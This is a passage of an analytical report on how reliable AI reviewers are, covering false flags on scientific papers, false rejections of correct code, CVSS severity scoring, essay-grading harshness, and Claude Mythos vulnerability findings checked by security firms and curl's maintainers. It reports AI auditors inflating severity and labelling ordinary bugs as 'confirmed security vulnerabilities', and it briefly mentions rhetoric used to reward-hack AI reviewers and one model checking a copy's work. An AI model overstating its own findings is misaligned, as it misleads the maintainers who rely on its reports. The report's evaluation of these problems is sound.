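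Mathematics is probably the less reliable lens, because the gap is so wide. For only 3% of the mathematics flags to be false, the module would have to be wrong about nine in ten of the astrophysics flags it called false, and about an even larger fraction of the machine-learning ones. But the true machine-learning figure could plausibly be 40% instead of 67%, and with 15 papers per field, other papers might give a different result. The team released its adjudication records, so mathematicians could check the disputed flags.

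### Why the overall share can mislead

When GPT-5.5 reviewed the clean machine-learning papers, it raised fewer false flags with the long prompt than with the one-sentence prompt, but a larger share of its flags were false. With the one-sentence prompt, 12 of its 131 flags were false (9.2%), compared with 9 of 69 (13.0%) with the long prompt.

The share rose because the long prompt roughly halved the number of flags about general issues, which are rarely wrong, so the total number of flags fell faster than the number of false ones. The long prompt gave readers about half as many flags to check and fewer false ones, and it raised the detection rate from 63.9% to 81.1%, even though a larger share of its flags were false. Readers also got 59 fewer flags that the adjudicators had not called false. Whether that is a loss depends on how many of those flags were worth reading, which these figures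 don't measure.

A hypothetical audit shows how false findings clustered in one lens affect the overall rate. Six lenses each produce 50 findings. In five of them, 4% of the findings are false, or two per lens. In the sixth, 60% are false, or 30. Overall, 40 of the 300 findings (13%) are false, and 75% of those come from the sixth lens.

The 13% doesn't describe any of the six lenses, so a reader who relies on it will be too suspicious of five of them and far too trusting of the sixth. Checking all 50 findings from the sixth lens removes 30 of the 40 false findings and keeps 20 true ones. If the reader checked 50 findings chosen at random from the whole audit, they would remove six or seven false ones on average.

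The pooled share also changes with the material. If the next piece of work is full of equations, the sixth lens, which checks mathematics, might produce 150 findings while the other five produce 30 each. On average, 96 of the 300 findings would be false, or 32%, although no lens has become less reliable. A share measured on one kind of work is therefore a poor guide to the share on another unless someone has sampled each lens separately.

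### Other tests count what reviewers miss, but not what they invent

Most planted-error tests measure only how often the errors are detected. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial of AI reviewing so far, held at AAAI-26, a major AI conference. In less than a day, and for under a dollar per paper, an AI system reviewed all 22,977 papers that reached the full review stage. Authors and human reviewers saw the AI review, clearly labelled, alongside at least two human ones.

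To test the system, the team planted 783 errors in copies of papers from the previous year's conference, one error per copy. The system mentioned 63.9% of them, compared with 42.9% for a model given a single prompt. It did best on errors of correctness, at 76.4%, and worst on misleading statements about a paper's significance, at 44.8%. An intermediate stage devoted to significance caught 53.2% of those misleading statements, so the system sometimes found a problem and then left it out of the final review.

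The team didn't check which findings were false. The nearest evidence is a survey with 5,834 responses, in which participants rated AI and human reviews on a scale from −2 to 2. AI reviews scored 0.67 points higher for identifying technical errors. But participants also rated them as more likely to contain technical errors, by 0.22 points, and to overemphasise minor issues, by 0.38, which concerns how serious an issue is rather than whether it exists. These ratings can't show what share of findings were false, because participation was voluntary and authors may dismiss correct criticism of their own papers.

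*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) planted errors in papers from eight fields, from econometrics to genomics. The best reviewer caught 71.6% of them, and six models together caught 83.3%. The team checked 40 of the planted errors by hand and found that 33 were valid, five were ambiguous and two weren't errors. A reviewer that sensibly ignores a planted "error" that isn't one gets a lower score, so planting errors doesn't guarantee a correct ground truth.

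The same team offered one of its reviewers to the public and let users vote on its comments. Users disliked 283 comments, and a model classed 38.5% of those as false. This isn't a false-positive share either, because it covers only disliked comments, and users voted on just 2.5% of the 27,587 they saw.

Combining reviewers catches more errors, but it also combines their false flags. In a smaller test, *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best reviewer, GPT-5.5, caught 71, and 11 reviewers together caught 93. GPT-5.5 wrote 512 comments, and nobody checked how many of those that didn't identify a planted error were true. Litvak argues that measuring this would require experts to verify each comment.

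The seven errors that every reviewer missed were all deletions. For example, Litvak had removed one paper's statement that the researchers reported all their measures and exclusions. A careful reader would ask about this, because researchers who leave out unfavourable measures can make a chance result look real. Tests that only insert mistakes can't show that reviewers miss deletions.

Planted errors may also differ from the mistakes that scientists make. *Tampered ML* (2026) describes an alternative called SPOT, a benchmark of real errors from papers with published corrections or retractions. SPOT includes only errors that somebody eventually noticed, so it probably underrepresents the errors that are hardest to find.

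### Do reviewers reject correct code?

In March 2026, Jin and Chen reported that models very often reject correct code. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, more than 700 pairs of correct and buggy programs from three sets of short programming problems. The models received the requirement and the program, but no test results. Jin and Chen used three prompts, which requested only a verdict, a verdict and an explanation, or a verdict, an explanation and a fix.

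On one set of problems, GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of the correct programs when it gave only a verdict, and 73.2% when it also had to explain its verdict and fix the program. The models most often justified a false rejection, in 48.2% of cases, with a broad claim that the program's logic was wrong, often without giving an input on which it would fail. In another 14.1%, they invented a requirement.

In November 2026, Farrag repeated the experiment with six newer models and found much lower false-alarm rates. The table shows the averages by model and label.

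| Models and labels | Verdict only | Verdict, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Original five models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Six newer models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Six newer models, labels checked with stronger tests | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Six newer models, labels adjudicated with counterexamples | 3.7% | 5.9% |

For the top row, Farrag averaged 15 equally weighted rates, one for each of the original five models on each of the three sets of problems. The second row is the same calculation for the six newer models, with the same programs and the same method of reading the verdicts. Better labels therefore can't explain the drop from 60.7% to 20.3%. The models, their settings and the way of accessing them all changed, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these changes.

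For the third row, Farrag ran the programs against the strongest public tests and excluded those whose labels failed the check. Farrag also counted each distinct program once, added Java versions of some problems and pooled all the verdicts. The resulting set contained 424 programs labelled correct. The last row removes 79 of these that turned out to be defective and restores a few programs the tests had wrongly excluded. The drop from 16.0% to 5.9% therefore comes only from correcting the labels.

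Asking for an explanation and a fix still raised the false-alarm rate in every comparison, by a factor of roughly 1.5. But from a starting rate of 3.7%, that adds about two false alarms per 100 correct programs, whereas the original models' average rate rose by almost 19 percentage points.

### Programs wrongly labelled correct

The labels were wrong for several reasons. The released code never ran the tests for one set of problems, MBPP, so all 533 programs labelled correct passed, along with 252 labelled buggy. When Farrag ran the tests, 507 of the programs labelled correct passed, and none of those labelled buggy did. The 533 pairs also repeated only 91 different problems, so eight defective programs counted as correct 46 times.

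Sometimes the problem itself was wrong. One was to find the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input, and its stated answer for 5 was 4. But the factorial of 4 is 24, which isn't divisible by 5. The "correct" program also returns 6 for 7, although 7 doesn't divide the factorial of 6. This program passed the stronger tests, so correctly rejecting it would have counted as a false alarm.

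Farrag then examined all 135 supposedly correct programs that at least one model had rejected under the longest prompt. Earlier checks had shown that 38 were defective, and new counterexamples exposed 39 more. In 29 of those 39 cases, a model that rejected the program had named the defect. Another 29 of the 135 were ambiguous, and 23 had no defect that Farrag could find.

Of these 39 programs, 22 fail only at a numeric limit, for example when a number grows too large for the program to store, and not everyone would call them defective. If such programs count as correct, the false-alarm rates are 5.0% for a verdict alone and 8.7% with an explanation and a fix. The adjudicated rates may be slightly too low. Farrag looked mainly at rejected programs, so some programs that every model accepted may have hidden defects and still count as correct.

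The choice of labels changes how many false rejections a developer should expect. Suppose 10 of every 100 submitted programs are buggy and the reviewer has to explain and fix. At the original five models' average rates, about 86% of its rejections would be false. For the newer models, Farrag calculates 59% with the checked labels and 35% with the adjudicated ones. A developer who believed the 59% figure might stop reading the rejections, even though most of them could be right.

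Many rejections of code were counted as false until someone looked for an input that would prove the reviewer right. Nobody has made a comparable effort for the mathematics flags in scientific papers, which is a reason for caution about counting those flags as false.

When a model explains a rejection and proposes a fix, the developer has something to test. When the newer models correctly rejected a buggy program, 93.1% of their fixes passed the tests. Applying a fix after a false alarm is riskier. Of 121 edits to programs still considered correct after adjudication, 28.9% failed the tests or didn't run.

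Stronger models raised fewer false alarms. With the checked labels and the longest prompt, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8% of correct programs and Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 18.6%. Being able to run code didn't guarantee fewer false alarms. Farrag also tested OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-6.2 Astra, on 143 correct and 157 buggy programs. It caught every buggy program but rejected 18.2% of the correct ones. It issued commands in 171 of the 300 reviews, but in 168 of those it ran only its own fix of the program. A successful run therefore showed only that the fix worked, and the original program could also have been correct.

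## Severity ratings compared with ratings agreed by people

An AI can find a real problem and still rate its severity wrongly. No test can determine severity, so researchers compare the AI's rating with one that people have agreed on. Software security is a good field for this comparison because it has a common severity scale with written rules.

### How CVSS produces a score

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. An assessor answers eight questions, and a formula turns the answers into a score. Four questions concern how easy the attack is: where the attacker has to be, whether the attack needs special conditions, whether the attacker needs an account, and whether a victim has to do something, such as open a file. Three concern the harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability, which roughly means how far the attacker can read data, change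 data or disrupt the service. The last question, called Scope, is whether the attack crosses an authorization boundary, for example by escaping from a virtual machine to the computer that runs it.

Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 count as low, 4.0 to 6.9 as medium, 7.0 to 8.9 as high and 9.0 or more as critical. If Scope is unchanged and there is some harm, the formula for version 3.1, from NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* (NVD is the US government's National Vulnerability Database), is

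score = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *I*)(1 − *A*)] + 8.22 × *AV* × *AC* × *PR* × *UI*,

rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10. *C*, *I* and *A* are fixed weights for the three kinds of harm, and the other four are weights for the ease of attack.

The *User Guide* (2019) from FIRST, the non-profit organisation that maintains CVSS, gives the example of a web server that reveals the administrator's password to anyone who sends it a certain request. The harm to confidentiality is rated high, which has a weight of 0.56, and the other two harms are zero. The harm part of the formula comes to 3.60 and the ease part to 3.89, so the score is 7.5.

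An attacker with that password might take over the whole server, but the guide tells assessors not to assume this, because nobody has shown that the attacker can reach a login prompt. The table shows how the score changes with the assessor's reading of the flaw.

| Reading of the password leak | Score | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker needs an ordinary account and learns the password | 6.5 | Medium |
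| Attacker needs no account and learns the password | 7.5 | High |
| Attacker needs no account and takes full control | 9.8 | Critical |
| The same, and the assessor also decides that Scope has changed | 10.0 | Critical |

One mistake can change the severity level. If the assessor's only mistake is to rate integrity as high, the score rises from 7.5 to 9.1, which is critical.

### Eight models and 240 reports

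In *Narratives Mislead*, Feng, Li and Zhang (2026) tested whether language models can assign these scores. They used 240 reports from Huntr, a platform that rewards outside researchers for reporting vulnerabilities. For each report, the vendor and the person who reported the flaw had agreed on the answers to all eight questions. Eight models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, scored the reports under up to four prompts each, for a total of 30 combinations of model and prompt.

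The best combinations gave the right severity level for 49.58% of reports, compared with 39.17% for always answering "medium". The smallest average error was 1.58 points. The choice of prompt made little difference to the larger models.

The combinations tended to overrate severity. Some overrated most of the reports, one of them 91.0%, while none underrated more than 47.9%. Every combination overrated at least 45.4%, but that minimum is weak evidence of a bias, because it counts errors of any size and a model with no bias would overrate about half of the reports it got wrong. The errors of the combination that underrated 47.9% must have been close to evenly split.

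The clearest failure was on minor flaws. When the prompt included a worked example (few-shot prompting), no model recognised more than one of the 25 low-severity reports. Uncertainty would explain some of this, since any unsure assessor would tend to avoid both ends of the scale. A simple word-counting program did this, rating 151 to 183 of the reports as medium. Seven of the eight language models instead put more reports in the "high" level than the 77 that belonged there, though some of the extra ones were critical flaws rated too low. Qwen2.5-7B rated only two reports as critical, when 43 were.

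Depending on the combination, between 5.0% and 41.6% of the ratings were wrong by at least two levels, such as when a low-severity flaw was rated high.

### Three ways to overrate a flaw

Feng and colleagues studied four reports in depth to find out why models overrate severity, and identified three confusions. All three can occur with the leaked password.

Models rate possible harm as if it were actual harm. One report described a flaw that let an attacker overwrite files, for instance to plant a program for controlling the server. The agreed rating for confidentiality was "none", because the flaw disclosed no data. Every model that gave a usable rating chose "high". DeepSeek-R1's explanation was that overwriting files would let the attacker run code, which would then expose data. The same reasoning would raise the password leak's score from 7.5 to 9.8.

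Models also treat severe harm as a sign that the attack crossed an authorization boundary. The CVSS specification gives the example of a flaw in Microsoft Word that lets an attacker compromise all of a computer's system files. Scope is unchanged because the same authority controls Word and those files, but all eight models answered that it had changed. For the password leak, this mistake would raise the score from 9.8 to 10.0.

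When information is missing, models score the worst case. Suppose a report on a password leak doesn't mention whether the attacker needs an account. A model that scores it as if no account is needed gives the leak 7.5, when the right score might be 6.5.

Assuming the worst is sometimes justified, though. FIRST tells assessors to assume a "reasonable worst-case" use when they score a software library, since they can't know which programs will use it. According to NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics*, NVD also assumes the worst when a vendor withholds details, and it gives a vulnerability published without any details a 10.0. A model that has learned from NVD's scores may be following the same practice when it assumes the worst.

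Feng and colleagues argue that high and low scores need different kinds of evidence. One plausible route to serious harm is enough for a high score, but a low score requires evidence that no worse route exists, which reports rarely contain. For example, a flaw that lets people upload any file may be minor if the server never runs uploaded files, but the report may not include that detail. This type of flaw was the hardest of the 11 they compared, with a median accuracy of 28.6%, though only one type had more than 18 reports.

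If this is right, a better prompt can't fix the problem, because the report lacks the necessary facts. The vendors who agreed to the low ratings presumably knew how their own products worked. An AI reviewer with access to the code could look for the same facts, for instance by checking whether any outside input can reach the faulty function.

### Older models and disputed labels

Most of the eight models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may well be more accurate. Feng and colleagues tried two Claude 5.5 models, but on only four reports. Claude Opus 5.5, which could run code and consult the specification, made no arithmetic errors, but it treated possible harm as actual harm. One report showed that a website let users change their account's email address without entering a password. Opus 5.5 scored this flaw 6.1, reasoning that an attacker could then reset the password and take over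 the account, although the report never claimed this. It scored the flaw 4.2 when the researchers separated the reporter's claims from the demonstrated effects.

The error in the model's 6.1 is hard to measure because the score was 2.6 points above NVD's 3.5 but 2.0 below Huntr's 8.1. NVD and Huntr disagreed on three of the four reports, and neither was always higher, so some of the errors in the main test may be reasonable disagreements. Second scores are also becoming rarer, because in April 2026 NIST, the US standards agency that runs NVD, stopped routinely adding its own score when the organisation submitting a vulnerability had already provided one.

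The reports may encourage high scores because the people who write them usually earn more for more serious flaws. *From Description to Score* (Jafarikhah, Thompson and Deans, 2025) instead used short database descriptions of over 31,000 vulnerabilities. According to Feng and colleagues, GPT-5 answered about 79% of the individual questions correctly. This isn't comparable with the 49.58% figure for severity levels, because one wrong answer can change the level. If errors were independent, a model with 79% accuracy would get all eight answers right only 15% of the time. In practice, the models misjudged many of the same vulnerabilities, and combining them helped only slightly.

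The models in both studies rated other people's findings, so neither study directly measures whether an AI auditor inflates the severity of its own findings. An auditor that writes "could lead to a full takeover" might rate the finding too high because of that wording, or it might rate it more accurately because it has read the code.

Reviews of scientific papers offer some indirect evidence. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists found that AI reviewers raised significant points at a higher rate than the best human reviewer of each paper, though the AI reviewers' points were less often correct. Participants in the AAAI-26 trial, however, thought AI reviews overemphasised minor issues. A direct test would compare the severity an auditor gives a finding with the severity maintainers assign to it, as people can do in real vulnerability programmes.

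### Harsh and lenient essay graders

In educational testing, "severity" means how harshly someone grades. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models grade 977 Portuguese essays, written as practice for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Eleven models graded more harshly than the human reference grades. The exception, Llama 3.3 70B, gave 30 points more than the reference on average, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 189 fewer, a spread of 219 points.

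Correlation, the usual measure of agreement, didn't reveal this difference between models. Every model's scores correlated with the human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56, because a correlation doesn't change when a grader takes 100 points off every essay. The human scores came from essay-correction websites and may be too generous, but this can't explain why the models differed from each other. On English essays graded by two trained people, all 11 models tested were harsher than the people. The harshest and most lenient models differed by 15% to 33% of the scale, while the two people differed by about 1%.

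New versions also changed the grades, in no consistent direction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 45 points more lenient than Sonnet 4, and Sonnet 4.6 was 133 points harsher than Sonnet 4.5. A school that switched from 4.5 to 4.6 would see its pupils' grades fall sharply even if their writing hadn't changed.

A model's harshness is stable only while the task stays the same. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the output is, moved a model's average by at most 9 points. Rewording the Portuguese instructions hardly changed which models were harshest, but rewording the English ones changed it considerably. Asking for a single overall score instead of five separate ones also made some models much harsher and others more lenient.

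### Generous paper reviewers

*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models' ratings of 898 machine-learning papers with those of human reviewers. Most models gave higher, more favorable ratings than people did, especially to weak papers. GPT-5.4 was an exception, rating papers about half a point lower than people did at two of the three conferences, and GPT-5.4-mini gave lower ratings than people at all three.

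Llama 3.3 70B had the largest gap, at 2.43 points on a ten-point scale. It was the only model that graded the Portuguese essays leniently, but its scores for the English essays were lower than the human ones by an average of 19% of the scale.

Changing the prompt can move an AI reviewer's scores from above people's to below them. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), all five AI reviewers gave higher scores than people when given a standard prompt. A strict prompt lowered the scores by 1.36 points on average, and three of the five then scored below people.

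Newer models disagree just as much. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) had six AI reviewers rate 150 papers submitted to ICLR 2027. On a scale from 0 to 10, Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text, gave an average rating of 8.43, and Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 3.95. Jev rated 99% of the papers "weak accept" or better, and Haiku 7%. There were no human ratings for comparison, but at least one of the two models must be far from what human reviewers would decide.

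The inflation may be milder in actual use. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) cites an estimate that AI-assisted reviews at ICLR 2024 scored higher than human ones in 53.4% of pairs, though people also contributed to the AI-assisted reviews.

The direction of the errors therefore varies by task. Models are mostly too harsh on software flaws and essays and too generous to papers. They don't always choose high numbers either, since their essay scores were mostly too low. A better explanation may be that models avoid the ends of a scale, which would explain why they rate weak papers generously and don't recognise low-severity flaws as low-severity. But when Sunkavalli checked four sets of English essays for this pattern, two showed it, one didn't, and one showed the reverse.

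Correcting an AI's ratings therefore requires measuring its error on the specific task, and measuring it again whenever the model or prompt changes. Sunkavalli tried this with Amazon's Nova Lite, which had wrongly failed 56% of all the Portuguese essays at a pass mark of 600. Adjusting its scores by its average error on 100 essays graded by people cut this to 10%. But the adjusted scores also wrongly passed 16%, so about a quarter of the essays still got the wrong result.

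## Vulnerability audits in use, checked by security firms and maintainers

Security programmes can directly test whether an AI inflates the severity of its own findings. Anthropic runs the largest programme with published figures, in which its Claude models search open-source software for vulnerabilities. Anthropic announced the best known of these models, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026. It at first gave access only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, because the model was so good at attacking software.

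Anthropic (2026) publishes the results on a dashboard. By 2 November 2026, the models had produced 37,966 candidate findings. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 6,009 (94.2%) valid. A false-positive share of about 6% would be good for any reviewer, but it covers only the findings the firms reviewed, and "valid" is used broadly here.

### What the firms count as valid

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple search. An agent gets a program, its source code and a short request to find a vulnerability. It reads the code to identify a possible vulnerability, runs the program to test it, and writes a report with steps to reproduce the problem. Many agents work at once, each focusing on a different file.

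Another Mythos agent then filters the reports. Its prompt presents each one as a bug report the user has received, and the agent has to say whether the bug is "real and interesting". The model is judging a copy's work, but in a new conversation and as if someone else had written the report. Khullar and colleagues found hardly any leniency in this arrangement.

Reviewers at one of six security firms that Anthropic has engaged then try to reproduce the problem, decide whether it is real, rate its severity and write a report for the project's maintainers. A finding counts as valid even if somebody had already reported the same bug, or if the maintainers are unlikely to fix it. Suppose Claude finds that a program crashes when its administrator loads a damaged configuration file. The maintainers may not care, because an administrator can shut the program down anyway, but the crash is real, so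 the finding counts toward the 94.2%.

This definition is reasonable for measuring whether Claude invents bugs, but too broad for measuring how many findings anyone needs to act on. Anthropic warns that the firms can make mistakes in both directions, and it considers the number of patches a more reliable sign of impact, although patches take time. By November, maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 reported vulnerabilities. They had "acknowledged" 3,635, which means only that they had responded to the report, possibly to reject it.

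### Which findings the firms saw

The firms had reviewed about 17% of the candidates. These were not a random sample because, according to Carlini and colleagues, Anthropic sends the most severe bugs to human reviewers first. In May 2026, the firms had reviewed 1,900 findings. Claude had rated roughly nine in ten of those high or critical, compared with 27% of all the candidates at the time.

Echo, a software supply chain company whose analysis appears in Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, points out that the high share of valid findings may describe only the best candidates. The share could also be higher among the remaining candidates, since dramatic claims may be more likely to be false than modest ones. Only checking a random sample of those remaining would settle this.

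Of the 5,087 vulnerabilities reported to maintainers by November, Anthropic had sent 3,225 (63%) directly, without the firms' check. The dashboard warns that these may contain false positives, so a maintainer can't assume that an unchecked report has a 94% chance of being right. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) put the number of unchecked reports at 1,129 by May and explained that maintainers sometimes ask for them. The November dashboard lists such requests as only one of the situations in which reports go out unchecked.

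The reports also included duplicates. Three of the dashboard's totals, including the number of reported vulnerabilities, fell from October to November. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says they fell mainly because many reported findings turned out to duplicate other Anthropic findings. Anthropic has stopped counting the duplicates, but the maintainers had already received them.

None of these figures gives a detection rate.

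### How often the severity ratings held up

Anthropic first published figures on severity in April. Outside contractors had reviewed 198 reports and given the same severity rating as Claude in 89% of them, and a rating within one level of Claude's in 98%. Carlini and colleagues extrapolated that, if this agreement held, Claude's remaining findings would include over a thousand more critical vulnerabilities and thousands more of high severity. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* objected that Anthropic hadn't disclosed how often Mythos flagged sound code as vulnerable.

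The May figures resolved that objection but reflected less well on Claude's severity ratings. By then, the firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had assessed 1,752 findings that Claude had rated high or critical.

| Result of the assessment | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, and high or critical | 1,094 | 62.4% |
| Valid, but less severe | 493 | 28.1% |
| Not valid | 165 | 9.4% |

Claude overrated the severity of a real bug three times as often as it reported a false one. Even among the real bugs, reviewers confirmed only 69% as high or critical, so the close agreement in the first 198 reports didn't hold in the larger group.

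By November the agreement looked excellent again. The dashboard compares Claude's first rating with the firm's rating for 1,868 findings.

| Claude's rating | Firm: critical | Firm: high | Firm: medium | Firm: low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 | 302 |
| High | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 | 1,128 |
| Medium | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 | 404 |
| Low | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 | 34 |

The two ratings match in 88.0% of cases. Claude rated 1,430 findings high or critical, and the firms kept 1,373 of them (96%) at one of those two levels. At first glance, Claude seems to have improved greatly since May.

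The improvement comes mostly from which findings the table includes. The table covers only those on Anthropic's disclosure ledger, a public list of findings the company has reported or plans to report. Anthropic prioritises reporting high and critical findings, so one that a firm downgrades to "low" is less likely to reach the ledger. By May, reviewers had moved 493 real findings below "high", but the November table, which spans the whole programme, contains only 57 such downgrades. Unless the firms later changed hundreds of ratings, more than 400 findings that Claude overrated are missing from the table.

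The remaining data in the table still show severity inflation. Claude rated findings higher than the firms did in 169 cases and lower in 56. Its critical ratings were the least reliable, with the firms upholding only 170 of 302. Claude rarely underrated findings that the firms considered critical, giving 170 of those 189 the same rating. Of the 55 findings that the firms rated low, Claude had rated 26 high or critical.

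### Maintainers rate lower still

Maintainers know how people use their software, and their ratings tend to differ from Claude's more than the firms' do. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, looked at the ledger findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The dashboard's November table has no maintainer ratings, so it can't be used to confirm or update this comparison.

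Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities and helps customers decide which to fix first, so the company benefits if people distrust the ratings that come with a finding. Anthropic benefits if people trust them, but its own May figures also showed heavily inflated ratings.

Echo found the same pattern in the first 27 findings to receive CVE numbers, the standard public identifiers for vulnerabilities. Claude had rated 23 of them high or critical, while maintainers and independent scorers rated 17 that high. Claude had overstated the severity of 13 and understated one, and the maintainers and scorers agreed with only one of its eight critical ratings. The exact rates mean little because there are so few findings and all were among the first that Anthropic made public.

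Garrity also doubts Anthropic's figure for the share of valid findings, because in September the ledger listed more withdrawn or duplicate entries (247) than fixed ones (202). This argument is weaker, since Anthropic marks an entry as withdrawn if it retracts the finding, if the issue was already known, or if an edit to the text requires a new entry. A finding that nobody has fixed yet may also be real.

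Garrity also made a stronger complaint, that Anthropic publishes severity levels without the underlying answers, such as whether an attacker needs an account. He raised it in June, in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, and again in September. When Claude rates a flaw critical and the maintainer rates it low, outsiders can't tell which answer the two disagree about.

Anthropic's explanation is that Claude rates findings before maintainers see them, and that projects have their own severity rules. The firms take some of those rules into account, which would explain why their ratings tend to be lower than Claude's. Anthropic's disclosure policy is generally to accept the maintainer's rating when the two disagree.

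### Two flaws with several ratings

Two of the findings Echo examined illustrate the disagreement. Temporal runs long jobs, called workflows, for different groups of users on shared servers. Each group has its own namespace, which should keep the others out. Claude noticed that the program checked one copy of the namespace's name but then acted on another, unchecked copy. It concluded that an attacker could change or delete other groups' workflows, and rated the flaw critical.

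Anthropic's *ANT-2026-DJBBBBPE · temporalio/temporal* (2026) describes a flaw that Claude found by reading Temporal's code. Temporal's developers scored its severity at 2.3 out of 10, which is low. To exploit it, an attacker needs a namespace that already holds a privileged internal credential, and can then affect only workflows they already know about. When the report went out on 8 May, nobody had reproduced the flaw by running the program, and no outside firm had rated it. Temporal had released a patch on 15 April, before it received the report.

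The low score is also open to question. Temporal provided the only score in the NVD entry, and it has a commercial reason to prefer a low one. According to the entry, the flaw also affected Temporal's hosted service when the attacker and the victim were on the same part of it.

Claude rated a flaw in MinIO, a program for storing large amounts of data, as critical. An outside firm rated it high, and MinIO's maintainers settled on medium. The attack requires the key that already gives its holder control of the whole storage cluster, and it only lets the attacker read data.

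In both cases, Claude correctly identified a flaw in the code but gave too little weight to what an attacker would need in order to exploit it. Feng and colleagues found a similar tendency to assume the worst in CVSS scoring. A firm that reproduces an attack must first obtain the necessary access, so it is less likely to overlook such conditions.

### Five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl

curl, a program and code library that transfers data over the internet, offers the most detailed view of what happens when AI findings reach a maintainer. It runs in phones, cars, televisions and servers, and its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, publishes the project's verdicts. Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, describes the first audit, from May. Someone with access to Mythos ran it on about 178,000 lines of curl's code and sent Stenberg the report.

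The report listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities", which the AI itself had confirmed. According to the report's note on methods, subagents read the files, and the main session checked every candidate against the source code before recording it.

curl's security team spent some hours on the five and agreed with one, which it rated low. Three were false positives, because they described shortcomings that curl's documentation already explains to programmers. The team considered the last one an ordinary bug. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts the number of false positives at four, presumably because it counts the ordinary bug as a false report of a vulnerability. Both counts are defensible.

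In this audit, Mythos was good at finding bugs but poor at judging whether they were vulnerabilities. The same report described about twenty bugs that Mythos did not classify as vulnerabilities, and Stenberg found barely any false positives among them.

curl is an unusually hard case. In the previous eight to ten months, other AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes, including probably a dozen or more vulnerabilities. The easy ones were gone, so the base rate was low. A project that has never run such a scan would probably get a better ratio of real vulnerabilities to false ones.

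The short list wasn't evidence that the rest of curl was clean, although the report stated that it had covered every minor protocol, every file parser and much else. Other researchers reported more suspected problems while Stenberg was still drafting his account. By November, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year.

### Forty-five more in November

In late October, curl joined OSS-Scanner, a service in which Anthropic scans open-source projects that sign up. An automated email arrived on 5 November with the subject line "Disclosing 45 security vulnerabilities in curl". The scanner had rated one medium and the other 44 low. It had also found 23 ordinary bugs, which the curl team had not yet analysed when Stenberg reported the verdicts in *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

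| Verdict of curl's maintainers | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| The reverse of the truth | 1 |

The last report described curl's correct method as a vulnerability and proposed a change that would have introduced the flaw the report claimed to have identified. A project that applied AI patches without reading them would have become less secure.

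Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) identified a real problem, but only five (11%) identified a vulnerability. The false-positive share was therefore 89% if the reports are judged as claims of a vulnerability, which is how the subject line presented them, and 9% if they are judged as claims that something was wrong.

Those two figures help explain how Anthropic's 94.2% and Stenberg's 11% can both be true. The firms count a real bug as valid even if the maintainers consider it outside what the project tries to defend against. Under that rule, many of curl's 36 ordinary bugs might have counted as valid, and the batch could have scored as high as 91%. Anthropic sent the batch after compiling the November dashboard, so the 94.2% includes none of these reports.

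The scanner rated nearly everything low, so it didn't inflate severity the way Claude did with Temporal and MinIO. But "low" is the bottom of curl's scale, and a finding below it isn't a vulnerability. The scanner's mistake was to give severity ratings to so many findings that weren't vulnerabilities. An organisation that measures severity inflation only among confirmed vulnerabilities would find one overrated report out of five and miss the 36 that should have had no rating.

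### A line that moves

curl had also recently decided to raise its requirements for low-severity vulnerabilities, so problems too unlikely to matter now count as ordinary bugs. Some of the 36 might have counted as vulnerabilities under the old standard, but it's unclear how many, so the 11% can't be compared directly with figures from before the change. Stenberg warns of this when he notes that ordinary bugs made up 80% of this batch, compared with about 43% of the vulnerability reports earlier in the year.

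Both sides of that comparison involve AI. Stenberg writes that AI had played some part in every one of the hundreds of reports curl had received in recent months. One possible difference is that researchers usually choose which findings to submit, while the scanner sent its whole list.

The bar is higher because each vulnerability creates work. Maintainers have to write an advisory and obtain a CVE number, and then everyone who uses curl has to respond. Many of the new reports involve combinations of options that an AI can construct but that nobody is likely to use. Stenberg sees no benefit to users in treating these as security problems, and he intends to reject more of them. A maintainer's verdict therefore depends on both the risk and how maintainers choose to spend their limited effort.

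People who report vulnerabilities have the opposite incentive. When curl decided in October to handle low and medium vulnerabilities in public, some worried that researchers might post a serious one there by mistake. Stenberg considered the risk small, because it is "basically unheard of" for a researcher to understate a problem. He also thinks human reporters are as bad as AI systems at telling bugs from vulnerabilities and at judging severity. AI tools may have learned to overstate problems from such reports, but none of this evidence tests this.

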